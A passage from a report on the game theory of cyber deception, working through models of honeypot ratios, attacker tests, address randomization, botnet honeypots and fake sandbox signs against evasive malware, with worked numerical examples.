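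In an equilibrium of such a game, the attacker's beliefs must also fit the defender's behaviour. The defender might present the two kinds of machine differently, so the attacker can tell them apart (a separating equilibrium). It might instead present them all the same way, so the attacker learns nothing (a pooling equilibrium), or present some of them in a way that gives partial information (a hybrid equilibrium).

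Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, analysed a game of this kind in which the defender can disguise real machines as honeypots and honeypots as real machines. According to the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, the game has no separating equilibrium, because the defender never wants to tell the attacker what a machine is. If the defender labelled every machine honestly, the attacker would attack only the real ones, and the defender would do better to switch the labels. If the defender labelled every machine falsely, an attacker who knew this would read the labels in reverse. Carroll and Grosu also found hybrid equilibria, in which the defender gains by revealing part of the truth.

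Carroll and Grosu's attacker can also test a machine before attacking. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) begins by solving a version without the test, using payoffs from Carroll and Grosu's model. Net of the cost of the attack, the attacker gains 15 from a real machine and loses 22 on a honeypot, so the break-even share of honeypots is 15/37, or about 40%. The attacker attacks every machine if the share is lower and none if it is higher. The result is the same whether the defender presents every machine as real or every machine as a honeypot, because the attacker ignores a label that is the same on all of them.

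The defender in this example gains 1 for each real machine that isn't attacked and 5 for each attack on a honeypot, and loses 10 for each real machine the attacker takes over. The defender averages about 0.6 per machine at 41% honeypots and about −4 at 40% (both calculated here from the payoffs). That one percentage point therefore matters a lot to the defender but very little to the attacker, who nearly breaks even either way.

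Pawlick and Zhu warn that an attacker who wants to do harm for its own sake might accept a small loss to inflict a large one, so a defender should keep the share of honeypots comfortably above break-even. A margin also helps because a real defender can only guess what a machine is worth to an attacker.

### When real machines can't change how they look

A defender may be able to choose how busy a honeypot looks, but how busy an office computer looks depends on its work. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models this restriction. An attacker sees only whether a machine looks active or quiet. Ordinary machines look active at a fixed rate γ, while the defender can make each honeypot look either way, though making one look active takes extra resources.

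The attacker gains more from attacking an active ordinary machine than a quiet one, but also loses more from attacking an active honeypot than a quiet one, because the defender learns more. Apart from the costs of attacking and of running honeypots, one side's gain is the other's loss.

Let r_a be the break-even number of honeypots per ordinary machine among machines that look active. It is the same (g − c)/(l + c) as before, with the gain and loss for active machines. Let r_q be the corresponding number for quiet machines. The equilibrium changes at two values of p, the share of all machines that are honeypots:

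p₁ = γr_a/(1 + γr_a)

p₂ = (γr_a + (1 − γ)r_q)/(1 + γr_a + (1 − γ)r_q)

The first threshold, p₁, is the break-even rule adjusted for γ. If every honeypot looks active, the honeypots mix only with the ordinary machines that also look active, so the defender needs r_a honeypots for each of those and none for the rest. At p₂, the defender has enough honeypots to bring both the active and the quiet machines to break-even.

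Suppose half of ordinary machines look active (γ = 0.5). An active ordinary machine is worth 3 to the attacker and a quiet one 2. An active honeypot costs the attacker 2 and a quiet one 1, and each attack costs 0.5. (In the paper's symbols, α = 1, f = 2, g = 2 and h = 1.5, where g is a multiplier and not the gain defined above.) Then r_a = (3 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 1, and

p₁ = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3

In an office with 100 ordinary computers, 50 look active, so 50 active honeypots make an active-looking machine equally likely to be a honeypot or an ordinary computer. Here r_q is also 1, so p₂ is one half, which means 100 honeypots.

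The table shows the three regimes for this office if making a honeypot look active costs the defender 0.5. The attack rates come from Xu and colleagues' formulas, and the last column was calculated for this report.

| Honeypots as a share of all machines | Honeypots that look active | Attacks on active-looking machines | Attacks on quiet-looking machines | Ordinary machines attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
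| Below 1/3 | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Some (75% when p is 40%) | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Above 1/2 | Some (33% when p is 60%) | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |

Below p₁, there are too few honeypots to make any attack unprofitable. Between p₁ and p₂, the defender makes just enough honeypots look active that the attacker only breaks even by attacking the active-looking group. The other honeypots stay quiet, but there are too few of them to protect the real machines that are quiet. Above p₂, the quiet group contains so many honeypots that the attacker avoids it altogether.

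Even above p₂, the attacker still attacks some active-looking machines. If those attacks stopped, the defender would have no reason to keep making honeypots look active. Nearly all the active-looking machines would then be real, and attacking them would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks just enough of them to justify the defender's expense. That share equals the cost of making a honeypot look active divided by the defender's gain when someone attacks it (0.5/2, or 25%, in this example).

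A defender who could commit to the expense of making honeypots look active would do better. Above p₂, the defender can make enough honeypots look active to deter attacks on active machines and leave enough quiet to deter attacks on quiet machines. If the attacker knew that the defender would keep to this plan, all attacks would stop. This follows from the paper's conditions, though Xu and colleagues don't consider commitment. In practice, a defender might commit by buying software that generates the activity automatically and can't easily be switched off to save money.

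### The best share in this model

Xu and colleagues then look for the share of honeypots that is best for the defender, measured by the total payoff over all machines divided by the number of ordinary machines. Below p₂, the information a honeypot is expected to gather is worth more than its upkeep, so the defender should add honeypots until the next threshold. Above p₂, it is worth less, so the defender should have as few honeypots as possible within that range. The best share is therefore next to p₁ or p₂. Under the paper's theorem, the defender calculates the payoffs at these points and chooses the highest.

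In the paper's numerical example, making a honeypot look active costs 80 and an attack on it is worth 100 to the defender. Xu and colleagues conclude that the defender should use the higher threshold when fewer than 79% of ordinary machines look active, and the lower threshold otherwise. When 85% look active, they recommend a share of honeypots just below 19%, at which the attacker attacks everything, and calculate a payoff of −33.5.

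That recommendation is wrong on the paper's own figures. For the same network, the paper's formula for the third regime gives a better payoff, −28.7, at a share just above 23%. The 79% seems to come from a general formula for the payoff at p₁ that is missing a term. The numbers listed for the example include that term, and with them the higher threshold is best for every γ.

By this report's calculation, the best share under the paper's assumptions is always just above p₂. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, when an attack just breaks even for the attacker, the defender loses, on average, exactly what the attacker spent on it. A share just above p₂ takes practically the same number of honeypots as one just below it, but the attacker attacks less often. Stopping at p₁ saves some honeypots but leaves every quiet machine open to attack. The extra honeypots always cost less than the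 damage from those attacks, because the model assumes that a quiet honeypot costs less to run than the defender gains when someone attacks it.

So a defender in this model always wants to deter as many attacks as possible. But this depends on assuming that what the defender learns from a honeypot is worth exactly as much as the attacker loses to it.

### Would real players reach the equilibrium?

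An equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour if the two sides would not reach it. Xu and colleagues therefore study a learning process called fictitious play. In each round, chance decides whether the machine under attack is a honeypot. The defender and the attacker each look at how often the other has taken each action so far, then choose the action that would have had the highest payoff against that record.

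Fictitious play provably converges to the equilibrium if the share of honeypots is slightly above or below the optimal threshold. The proof doesn't cover the threshold itself, where more than one equilibrium exists, or one special value of γ, at which the active ordinary machines together are worth exactly as much to the attacker as the quiet ones together. The proof uses a table with two rows for the defender's honeypot plans and four columns for the attacker's plans. Mathematicians had already shown that fictitious play converges in two-row tables when certain ties are absent.

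In a simulation with γ at 50% and about 29% honeypots, the attacker settled on attacking 80% of active-looking machines and no quiet ones, as the theory predicts. Most of the change happened in the first 10,000 of the 100,000 rounds.

The result assumes an attacker who knows the payoffs, the share of honeypots and γ, and who learns only how the defender makes honeypots look. The attacker infers this from the total number of machines that look active. Gangs that scan the whole internet might collect 10,000 observations quickly, but they wouldn't know what share of one company's machines are honeypots. An intruder in a single office has far too few attempts to learn this way, and the defender would presumably change the network in the meantime.

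### Spoiling the attacker's product

Honeypots can reduce the profits of an attacker who sells access to infected machines, even if they cost the attacker nothing directly. A botnet is a network of infected computers that one person controls and often rents out, for example to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In *Botnet Economics* (2008), Li, Liao and Striegel proposed letting botnets infect virtual machines that defenders run. These virtual bots make the strength of an attack uncertain, which cuts the profits of the botnet's owner and customers without anyone having to catch them.

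In an example made up for this report, a customer needs 1,000 working machines to knock out a website and will pay $1,000 to do it, so each working machine is worth $1. If the customer knows that 20% of the botnet's machines are virtual ones that do nothing, renting about 1,300 machines makes success almost certain. That is only slightly more than the 1,250 that would include 1,000 working machines on average, because the share that works varies little in a rental that large.

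The customer does worse when the share of virtual bots is unknown. If it might be anything up to 40%, the customer has to rent 1,667 machines to be sure of getting 1,000 that work, and will pay at most $0.60 for each. If each machine costs the owner $0.50 to infect and keep, the owner's profit per machine falls 80%, from $0.50 to $0.10. Defenders would therefore gain by varying the number of virtual bots from one botnet to the next and keeping it secret.

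The scheme relies on the machines appearing to work when the botnet's owner checks them and failing when a customer uses them. As with dummy machines, the defender must make them look functional without letting them harm anyone. An owner who found a cheap way to test what each bot really sends could remove the virtual ones. A company's honeypots mainly protect that company, but a spoiled botnet is less useful against every possible victim, so each defender has an incentive to let others pay for spoiling it.

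### What the defender wants

A defender can calculate from the break-even share how many honeypots will deter an attacker, but not whether deterrence is worth the price. Suppose an office has 100 real computers and an attacker loses a tenth as much on a honeypot as it gains from a real computer. Deterrence then takes 1,000 honeypots. At $17 a month each, the running cost of the Chameleon honeypot described earlier, they come to $17,000 a month. If the attacker's loss on a honeypot equaled its gain from a real computer, 100 honeypots would be enough, at a tenth of the price. A defender may therefore get more for its money by increasing the attacker's loss on each honeypot, for example by quickly sharing what the honeypot records with other companies, than by installing more honeypots.

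In the simple model, a defender who can afford only half the necessary honeypots gets no deterrence. The honeypots still raise an alarm when someone touches them, and they divert some attacks from real computers. If 500 of the office's 600 machines are honeypots and an intruder has time to attack only six at random, the intruder hits about one real computer, rather than the six they would hit without honeypots. Honeypots don't divert any attacks from a program that attacks every machine it can find.

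Some defenders also want attackers to come. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* describes honeypots as a limited resource that defenders use to gather information and to distract attackers from real targets, and neither use works on an attacker who stays away. A research group that studies new malware learns nothing from a network that all attackers avoid, and a company may accept some risk for warning of an intruder's methods.

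With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, the attacker breaks even when 15 of every 37 machines are honeypots. If the attacker stays away, the defender gains 22, or 1 for each real machine. If the attacker attacks everything, the defender loses 220 on the real machines and gains 15 times the value of watching one attack. By this report's calculation, being attacked is better for the defender only if that value is above about 16, more than three times the 5 used in their model. A defender who valued watching an attack that highly would keep honeypots just below 40% of the machines, to record as many attacks as possible without deterring the attacker.

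The value of watching attackers is unlikely to stay constant. The first recording of a new break-in method might be worth far more than 16, and the hundredth recording of the same method almost nothing. A company whose real machines hold anything important would usually do better to deter attackers from them and put its research honeypots on a separate network.

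## What happens when the attacker can test a machine before attacking?

A defender needs many more decoys to deter an attacker who can test each machine first, even if the test makes mistakes. Suppose a network has 100 real machines and 100 decoys, and a test flags 80% of the decoys but also 10% of the real machines. If the attacker skips every flagged machine, 90 real machines and 20 decoys remain, so only 18% of the remaining machines are decoys. To bring that share back to one half, 90 decoys would have to pass the test. Only one in five does, so the defender would need 450 decoys, or 4.5 per real machine instead of one.

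In general, let β be the test's detection rate, the share of decoys that it flags, and α its false-alarm rate, the share of real machines that it flags. The test multiplies the number of decoys needed per real machine by (worked out here)

(1 − α)/(1 − β)

A defender who needed ten decoys per real machine to reach the break-even share would now need 45, or 4.5 times as many. The test's detection rate matters much more than its false-alarm rate. Raising detection from 80% to 90% doubles the factor to 9, while eliminating false alarms at 80% detection raises it only to 5.

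Attackers who know what to look for can do much better than 80%. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) report that AI attackers identified 19% of honeypots without special knowledge and 97% with it, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. By the formula, that knowledge raises the factor from about 1.2 to 33.

An attacker who avoids every machine a test flags will miss some real victims, so the test isn't always worth following. Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021), in *Gotta catch 'em all*, scanned 2.9 billion internet addresses and identified 21,855 honeypots, along with more than 354,000 other systems that might be vulnerable. A test that wrongly flagged a tenth of those other systems would have raised more false alarms than there were honeypots, which is why the researchers used several steps before labelling a system. In the office-sized example, if the attacker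 loses as much on a decoy as it gains from a real machine, the test is worth following only when there is more than one decoy for every eight real machines, because with fewer decoys even a flagged machine is more likely to be real.

Testing also takes time or money, and the attacker pays for it on every machine, including the decoys that the test exposes. If each test costs v, a real machine brings in g and a decoy costs l, then testing and attacking stop paying when the number of decoys per real machine reaches

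((1 − α)g − v)/((1 − β)l + v)

With g and l at 100 and v at 5, deterrence takes 3.4 decoys per real machine instead of 4.5. Even with a perfect test, the attacker expects to gain nothing when there are 19 decoys per real machine. Decoys that the attacker can always detect can therefore still deter attacks if there are enough of them and testing costs enough.

This cost is easy to measure for AI attackers, because every step uses paid computing. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) models an AI attacker with a fixed budget. The attacker drops machines that are obviously suspicious, ranks the rest and tests again after getting in. The ranking has the same form as the break-even calculation. A machine scores higher the more likely it is to be genuine and the more serious its weakness, and it loses points for the risk that it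 is a honeypot. The paper reports that this method let the attacker spend its budget effectively in a test network of 12 real machines and 8 honeypots.

### Malware that recognises some sandboxes

The half-coverage result of Sikdar and colleagues assumes that malware can never tell a sandbox from a real machine of the same type. Suppose instead that it recognises a sandbox with probability t and hides, and otherwise attacks as before. It then gets through and harms a share t of the defended machines. If an office defends 40 of its 100 computers and t is 20%, the malware harms 8 defended computers, compared with none under the original assumption.

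Adding dummy machines doesn't save those eight, because dummies work by getting malware to attack when it detects nothing unusual, and it already does that. The table shows the effect in an office that defends every computer, where all the machines otherwise look alike and the malware's author values a dummy as much as a real computer (calculated for this report).

| Chance that malware recognises a sandbox (t) | Computers harmed without dummies | Computers harmed with one dummy per computer |
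|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Once malware recognises half of all sandboxes, it attacks whenever it sees nothing unusual, with or without dummies, so the dummies achieve nothing.

The malware's author has a harder choice if the clue also appears on some real computers, as most clues do. The clue then splits the machines into two environment types, those with it and those without, and the theorem applies to each. Malware should ignore the clue unless the sandboxes that show it outnumber the undefended computers that show it. Suppose one real computer in ten shows the clue. If 10% of computers are defended, the malware should attack even when nine sandboxes in ten show the clue. If 40% are defended, it should avoid machines with the clue once more than 15% of sandboxes show it. A company with few customers can therefore use a much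 less convincing sandbox than a company with many.

### When a disguise leaves traces

The defender can respond to a test by changing how machines look. In a game by Píbil, Kiekintveld and colleagues, described in the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot appears. Attackers may probe a machine first, but they sometimes get the wrong answer. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) puts such an unreliable test into a signalling game.

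In the honeypot example, real machines are naturally active and honeypots naturally quiet. The defender can run a program that makes a honeypot look busy, or restrict a real machine so that it looks idle. The attacker sees how active the machine looks and may also get a warning that it is disguised. The warning appears with probability β if the machine is disguised and α if it isn't, and both sides know these rates. A warning therefore suggests that a busy-looking machine is a honeypot, or that a quiet-looking one is real.

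With β at 0.9, α at 0.3 and the attacker's payoffs from the previous section (a gain of 15 from a real machine and a loss of 22 on a honeypot), the share of honeypots determines which of five regimes applies. The last boundary and the attack rates in the third row come from applying the paper's formulas.

| Honeypots as a share of all machines | How the defender presents machines | What the attacker does |
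|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All active or all quiet | Attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | All active | Attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | A random mixture | Attacks 75% of real machines and 25% of honeypots |
| 67% to 83% | All quiet | Attacks nothing |
| Above 83% | All active or all quiet | Attacks nothing |

When either real machines or honeypots are common enough, no warning would change the attacker's mind. Otherwise, the attacker pays attention to warnings, and the defender can no longer present every machine the same way. For example, when 28% of machines are honeypots, the defender fakes activity on about half of the honeypots and quietens about 9% of the real machines. The attacker believes a machine's appearance if there is no warning, and disbelieves it five times in six if there is one.

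Without warnings, this attacker would be deterred if 40% of the machines were honeypots, or about two for every three real machines. With warnings, it takes 67%, or about two for every real machine, which triples the number of honeypots per real machine. The formula at the start of this section would give a sevenfold increase, but here the defender can also make the real machines quieter, so that the test's many false alarms work against the attacker.

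The kind of error the attacker's test makes matters as well as the number of errors. Pawlick and colleagues prove that, when the attacker gains equally from judging either kind of machine correctly, the defender presents machines honestly more often if the test produces more false alarms than misses, and less often if it produces more misses. In their numerical experiments, for a given gap between β and α, the attacker did best with a test that made both errors equally often.

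### How a test can help the defender

A test always helps the attacker in these experiments but doesn't always hurt the defender. Pawlick and Zhu found this in 2015 with a weaker test, which detects 80% of disguises and raises false alarms half the time. The table gives the results at four shares of honeypots, calculated here from the two papers' formulas with the defender's payoffs from the previous section.

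| Honeypots as a share of all machines | Real machines attacked, no test | Real machines attacked, with test | Defender's payoff per machine, no test | Defender's payoff per machine, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| 35% | 100% | 62% | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| 50% | 0% | 62% | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At 35% honeypots, an attacker without a test gains slightly by attacking every machine. The test makes the attacker more selective, and because it is often wrong, the attacker leaves 38% of the real machines alone. The defender also records fewer attacks on honeypots, but in this example each real machine spared raises the defender's payoff by 11 (from -10 to 1), while each lost recording lowers it by 5. Both sides gain from the test between about 30% and 40% honeypots. From 40% to about 52%, the test hurts the defender badly, because an attacker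 without it would have stayed away.

The later paper compares three tests of different accuracy. The defender does best against the most accurate test when 10% of machines are honeypots, and against the least accurate when 40% are. When honeypots are rare, the attacker ignores a poor test and attacks everything, and holds back only if the test is good. At 40%, the attacker does better to follow even a poor test, and a better one only helps it find the real machines. Below the break-even share, the defender is best off when the attacker's test is just good enough to use. A perfect test is worse for the defender than no test. At 35% honeypots, the attacker would attack every real machine and no honeypots, leaving the defender with a payoff of −6.5.

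Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every trace of deception, because the traces sometimes deter attackers. This advice suits a defender who can't afford enough honeypots to reach the break-even share. A defender who can would do far better to hide the traces and add honeypots, since the payoff just above a 40% share is about 0.6 without a test. Whether traces help also depends on the attacker's payoffs and error rates.

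### Making test results expire

A defender can also limit what an attacker learns by testing. Many virtual decoys share one physical computer, so they tend to answer more slowly than real machines. *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense* (Clark, Sun and Poovendran, 2013) models an attacker who uses this difference. Reply times vary, so one reply is weak evidence, and the attacker's best plan is to keep probing until the attacker's estimate of the probability that the machine is real rises above one fixed limit or falls below another.

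In their simulation, a network has one real machine and 99 decoys. The real machine replies in 100 milliseconds on average and the decoys in 120. To tell them apart, the attacker needs more than a hundred replies from each machine, which takes about 14 seconds, so testing the whole network one machine at a time would take about 23 minutes. The attacker mistakes at most 5% of real machines for decoys and at most 25% of decoys for real machines. At those limits, the defender needs 3.8 times as many decoys, according to the formula at the start of this section.

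As the attacker tests machines, it builds a list of the decoys it has exposed. The defender can make the list useless by giving every machine a new network address. The real machines have to change too, or the attacker could recognise them by their unchanged addresses. But every change disconnects legitimate users, so the defender has to decide when it is worth the disruption.

Changing addresses costs nothing when nobody is connected, so the defender should always do it then. Otherwise the decision depends on how many machines the attacker scans per second. The defender should wait for the users to finish if that rate is below

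nb(ω − λ)

where n is the number of machines, b is the weight the defender gives to one broken connection, and ω and λ are the rates at which connections end and begin. If the attacker scans faster than this, the defender should change addresses at once whenever the extra risk of discovery from waiting outweighs the broken connections. In the simulation, 1.1 connections end and 1 begins each second. Suppose b is 0.05, so that breaking one connection is as bad as a rise of five percentage points in the chance of discovery. The threshold for 100 machines is then one machine every two seconds (worked out here).

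More decoys give the defender more time. Against the fastest scanning in the simulation, the defender could wait until nobody was connected before changing the addresses. By then, the attacker had a 10% chance of having found the real machine in a network of 1,000 machines, and a 1% chance in a network of 10,000.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Cyber Defense* (Clark, Sun and colleagues, 2015) models an attacker who sees the defender's rule for changing IP addresses and then chooses how fast to scan. In equilibrium, the attacker scans right at the threshold that triggers a change, or doesn't scan at all if the expected gain doesn't justify keeping the connections open. In a simulated network of 100 machines, the chance of finding the real one rose in proportion to the number of connections the attacker opened at once, up to the threshold. Past the threshold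 it fell to zero, because the defender changed the addresses as soon as scanning began. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can find it by scanning gradually faster until the addresses change.

In the same paper, the attacker chooses how many probes to send, and the defender chooses how fast the decoys answer, knowing that computing power used for decoys slows the real machine. When that slowdown mattered little, the best decoys answered as fast as the real machine. The more the slowdown mattered, the slower the best decoys were. Some attackers instead look for features that a decoy fails to imitate. Against them, the best mixture in the simulation was about half very simple decoys and half complete ones. With this mixture, the attacker can't rely on a quick check, and the defender doesn't have to run a full imitation every time.

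Both papers assume the defender can tell how fast the attacker is scanning, which is reasonable because legitimate users have no reason to contact a decoy. An attacker can stay below the threshold by scanning slowly, but this gives the defender more chances to change a machine's address while nobody is connected to it, unless it is a real machine that is never idle.

In the simulations in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023), the more honeypots a network had, the less it mattered how often its addresses changed. Two honeypots cut the attacker's chance of success from 100% to below 40%, however often the addresses changed. Even with fixed addresses, two honeypots in a network of ten machines reduced the chance that the attacker would take over every vulnerable machine from 77% to 34%.

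### Honeypots inside a botnet

A botnet's operator can test whether a machine that has joined is a honeypot by ordering it to attack a target that the operator secretly controls and checking whether the attack arrives. If the attack is blocked, the honeypot is exposed. This test is harder to pass because the people running the honeypot can't tell it from a real order, so if they let the attack through, they may harm a real victim and be legally liable.

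Hayatle (2013), in *Analytical Models for the Interaction Between Botmasters and Honeypots*, treats this as a Bayesian game, one in which a player starts with a belief about something hidden and updates it as evidence arrives. Here the operator doesn't know whether a machine is a honeypot. Let E be what the operator gains by exposing one, R the revenue when a machine joins a real attack, and L the honeypot's liability for joining. If tests and real orders cost the operator the same, the equilibrium is

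p* = L/(E + L)

q* = E/(E + R)

where p* is the share of tests among the orders to a machine that the operator is sure is a honeypot, and q* is the share of orders that the honeypot obeys. The first makes the honeypot indifferent between obeying and refusing, and the second makes the operator indifferent between testing and attacking. An operator who is less sure sends proportionally fewer tests. In a large botnet with few honeypots, one machine adds little revenue and exposing a honeypot is valuable, so the honeypot should obey most orders. In a small botnet full of honeypots, it should refuse most of them, because losing one hardly matters.

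However, the operator keeps learning about the machine, while the honeypot learns nothing about which orders are tests. Suppose ordinary machines obey 70% of the time, since their owners switch them off and firewalls block some attacks, and a honeypot obeys 50% of the time. An operator who starts at even odds becomes more than 80% sure that the machine is a honeypot after three refusals in a row. By mixing obedience and refusal well, the honeypot can delay that level of certainty to about 18 tests, but if it obeys only 50% of the time, the operator eventually finds out.

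A honeypot that obeys every order stands out, because ordinary infected machines don't. If they are on for only eight hours a day, five days a week, they obey less than a quarter of orders. The safest disguise is to obey exactly as often as an ordinary machine. The operator's belief about whether the machine is a honeypot would then never change, but the honeypot would have to take part in the same share of real attacks.

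Hayatle works through an example in which a honeypot receives 30 orders and obeys half of them. It takes part in 12 of the 22 real attacks and obeys 3 of the 8 tests. The thesis gives the figure for tests as three in five, but its list of orders contains eight tests. If each attack needed three steps in succession, the honeypot would complete only one in seven. Refusing one step of a longer attack therefore reduces the harm, though Hayatle still considers the liability considerable.

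The virtual bots that Li, Liao and Striegel proposed have the same problem. If the botnet's owner hides the checks among real orders, the bots cannot distinguish the checks they should pass from the orders they should fail to carry out.

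## Can real machines be protected by making them look like decoys?

Malware that stays inactive when it detects signs of a sandbox will also stay inactive on an ordinary computer that shows those signs. A defender can therefore protect real machines by planting false signs of analysis on them, and this works against much of the malware that checks for such signs. However, the malware's author loses a potential victim with each machine that carries them. If at least half of all machines are defended, the author starts to attack machines with the signs once they make up between a third and a half of the total. The sandboxes, which show the same signs, then begin to catch the malware.

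### Fake honeypots

*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed this kind of disguise as a defence against human intruders. A "fake honeypot" is an ordinary computer with clues that suggest a honeypot, such as traces of monitoring tools or suspiciously few files. Intruders who avoid honeypots should avoid it too.

In their model, the intruder compares the time needed to finish an attack with the time needed to start again elsewhere. Let r be the time it takes to examine a new machine, c the time to break into it, p the intruder's estimate of the chance that the present machine is a honeypot, and h the worth of a honeypot relative to an ordinary machine. Let d be the future time the intruder loses for each minute spent on a honeypot, because defenders learn from it. The intruder should leave if the attack still needs more than

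(r + c)(1 − p(1 − h))/(1 + pd)

With r at 1 minute, c at 30, h at 0.2, d at 0.03 and p at one half, this comes to about 18 minutes. A machine that has an even chance of being a honeypot is worth 60% of an ordinary one, so it deserves only about 60% of the time. The whole attack takes 31 minutes, so the clues have to make the intruder half certain within the first 13. (Rowe and colleagues give the defender until 60% of the attack is over, but their formula measures the time remaining.)

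An intruder can also test whether a suspected honeypot is a fake. Rowe and colleagues calculate that when a tenth of machines are fake honeypots, such a test is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 26 seconds, which few good tests would. They conclude that fake honeypots are useful when they make up 10% of machines or less, and that testing for them becomes worthwhile for attackers at 50% or more. If attackers learned to ignore the clues, they would also ignore them on real honeypots, which would then record more attacks.

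The evidence that clues suggesting a machine is a decoy drive intruders away is weak. Rowe and colleagues ran real honeypots for 46 weeks, made them gradually more obvious, and saw attacks decrease. But new machines attract more attacks because they are new, and the researchers had no similar machine without clues for comparison. They also asked 14 students and staff to pick the genuine one of two texts or file listings. The participants were right 64% of the time on texts, but only 54% of the time on file listings, which was no better than guessing.

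A defender can also replace a honeypot that attackers have recognised with an ordinary system. According to *Honeypot Deception Tactics*, that system may be safer because the attackers still avoid it.

### False signs for malware

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on malware they collected in 2006 and 2007. They planted a few false signs of virtual machines and debuggers on an ordinary Windows computer. Of the 6,205 samples they could compare, 656, or 11%, did less harm than on an unaltered computer. Nineteen of these set off the Windows error reporter, so they may have crashed rather than hidden. The 656 were a quarter of the 2,625 samples that did less in a real virtual machine or under a real debugger. When the researchers ran those 656 with fewer security updates installed, the false signs prevented 70% of attempts to connect to the network, compared with 99% for a real debugger.

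The disguise did not need to be thorough, because malware loses much more by failing to detect a real monitor than by skipping one victim. Chen and colleagues argue that malware should therefore quit if any of its tests is positive. A defender then needs to show only one of the signs the malware looks for, while a sandbox designer has to remove all of them.

The best-known system of this kind is SCARECROW, by Zhang and colleagues (2020). Some of its design appears in an IBM patent, *Deactivating Evasive Malware* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which describes two kinds of false sign. Some are permanent additions, such as a dummy program that resembles an analysis tool. Others are false answers given when a suspect program checks what is running on the computer. The operating system intercepts the request and adds tools that aren't there to the reply. The signs can imitate applications,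 parts of the operating system or hardware. The designers take them from published malware reports and comparisons of analysis environments.

SCARECROW "deactivated" 89.56% of the evasive samples its developers tested, as well as variants of the ransomware WannaCry and Locky. Deactivated malware ran the code its author had written for analysis environments, so it either quit or did something harmless. It could still be on the computer and might attack if someone removed the disguise.

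The percentage covers only malware already known to be evasive. Maffia and colleagues found at least one evasion technique in about 40% of samples from 2020, so the same success rate would stop at most about 36% of all malware (calculated here). That is three times the share that Chen and colleagues stopped, but the samples and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evasive Windows Malware*, tried a similar defence on 18 real samples and changed the behaviour of 14. Those 14 came from only three groups, each with much shared code, so they are weaker evidence than 14 unrelated samples would be. Of the four samples with unrelated code, two behaved as before and two crashed with or without the defence. The researchers note that the defence needs constant updates, like a list of known malware, and can't affect malware that checks its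 surroundings in ways the defence doesn't cover. It had no significant effect on the speed of four ordinary programs, but it caused a slowdown of about 15% in a program that did almost nothing except check its surroundings.

Disguising real machines as decoys seems to be uncommon outside laboratories. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a free "malware scarecrow" for Windows 10 and 11 that its developer published in July 2024 and last changed that October.

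### How many machines can use the disguise?

If everyone installed such software, malware that hid at every sign of a sandbox would have no victims, so its author would change the rule for hiding. The calculations below, which are this report's own, use the sandbox game to find when the author would do so under the simplest assumptions.

Suppose all sandboxes show the signs and so does a share s of real machines, which are equally common among defended and undefended machines. Malware can't tell a disguised real machine from a sandbox. SCARECROW comes close to this when it runs in both places, since its developers found that it made sandboxes and users' computers indistinguishable to the leading detection methods of the time. Malware that sees no signs knows it is on a real machine and always attacks. If it sees signs, it attacks with probability ρ. The share of all machines that it harms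 is

(1 − Dρ)(1 − s + sρ)

The first factor is the chance that no sandbox stops the malware, and the second is the chance that it attacks the real machine once it gets there. If the malware always hides when it sees the signs, it harms every undisguised machine, whether or not it is defended, but does not harm any disguised machine.

Now suppose that it attacks very slightly more often when it sees signs. It gains victims among the disguised machines in proportion to s. It also loses some defended machines without the disguise, in proportion to D(1 − s), because the sandboxes catch it there. It should therefore go on hiding as long as s is no more than D(1 − s), or

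s ≤ D/(1 + D)

The limit is one half if all machines are defended, one third if half are, and about 9% if only a tenth are. It falls as fewer machines are defended because malware that risks little by running in sandboxes gains little by hiding.

| Machines with the disguise (s) | Attack probability when malware sees signs, half of machines defended | All machines harmed | Attack probability when malware sees signs, all machines defended | All machines harmed |
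|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 83% | 51% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Beyond the limit, the disguise no longer protects a machine completely. When half of all machines are defended and half are disguised, a disguised machine without a sandbox suffers harm half the time. But total harm keeps falling as more machines are disguised, because the sandboxes are working again. Without any disguises, malware recognises every sandbox and harms every defended machine. When every machine is disguised, malware can't use the signs to identify sandboxes, and the results match those for sandboxes that look exactly like real computers.

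The half-coverage result depends on the same trade-off, because malware that hides from sandboxes also spares real machines that look like them. In the office example, 40 defended laptops had sandboxes that looked like the 60 undefended desktops. Suppose instead that the sandboxes are recognizable and the defender makes some desktops look like them. If 30 desktops are disguised, malware that stays inactive wherever it sees signs of a sandbox harms the 40 laptops and the 30 plain desktops, which is better for its author than the 60 desktops it would harm by attacking everywhere. If 50 are disguised, hiding harms only 50 machines, so the malware attacks everywhere and the sandboxes protect every laptop. In both setups, hiding is worse for the author when the undefended machines that look like sandboxes outnumber the defended machines that hiding lets the malware reach.

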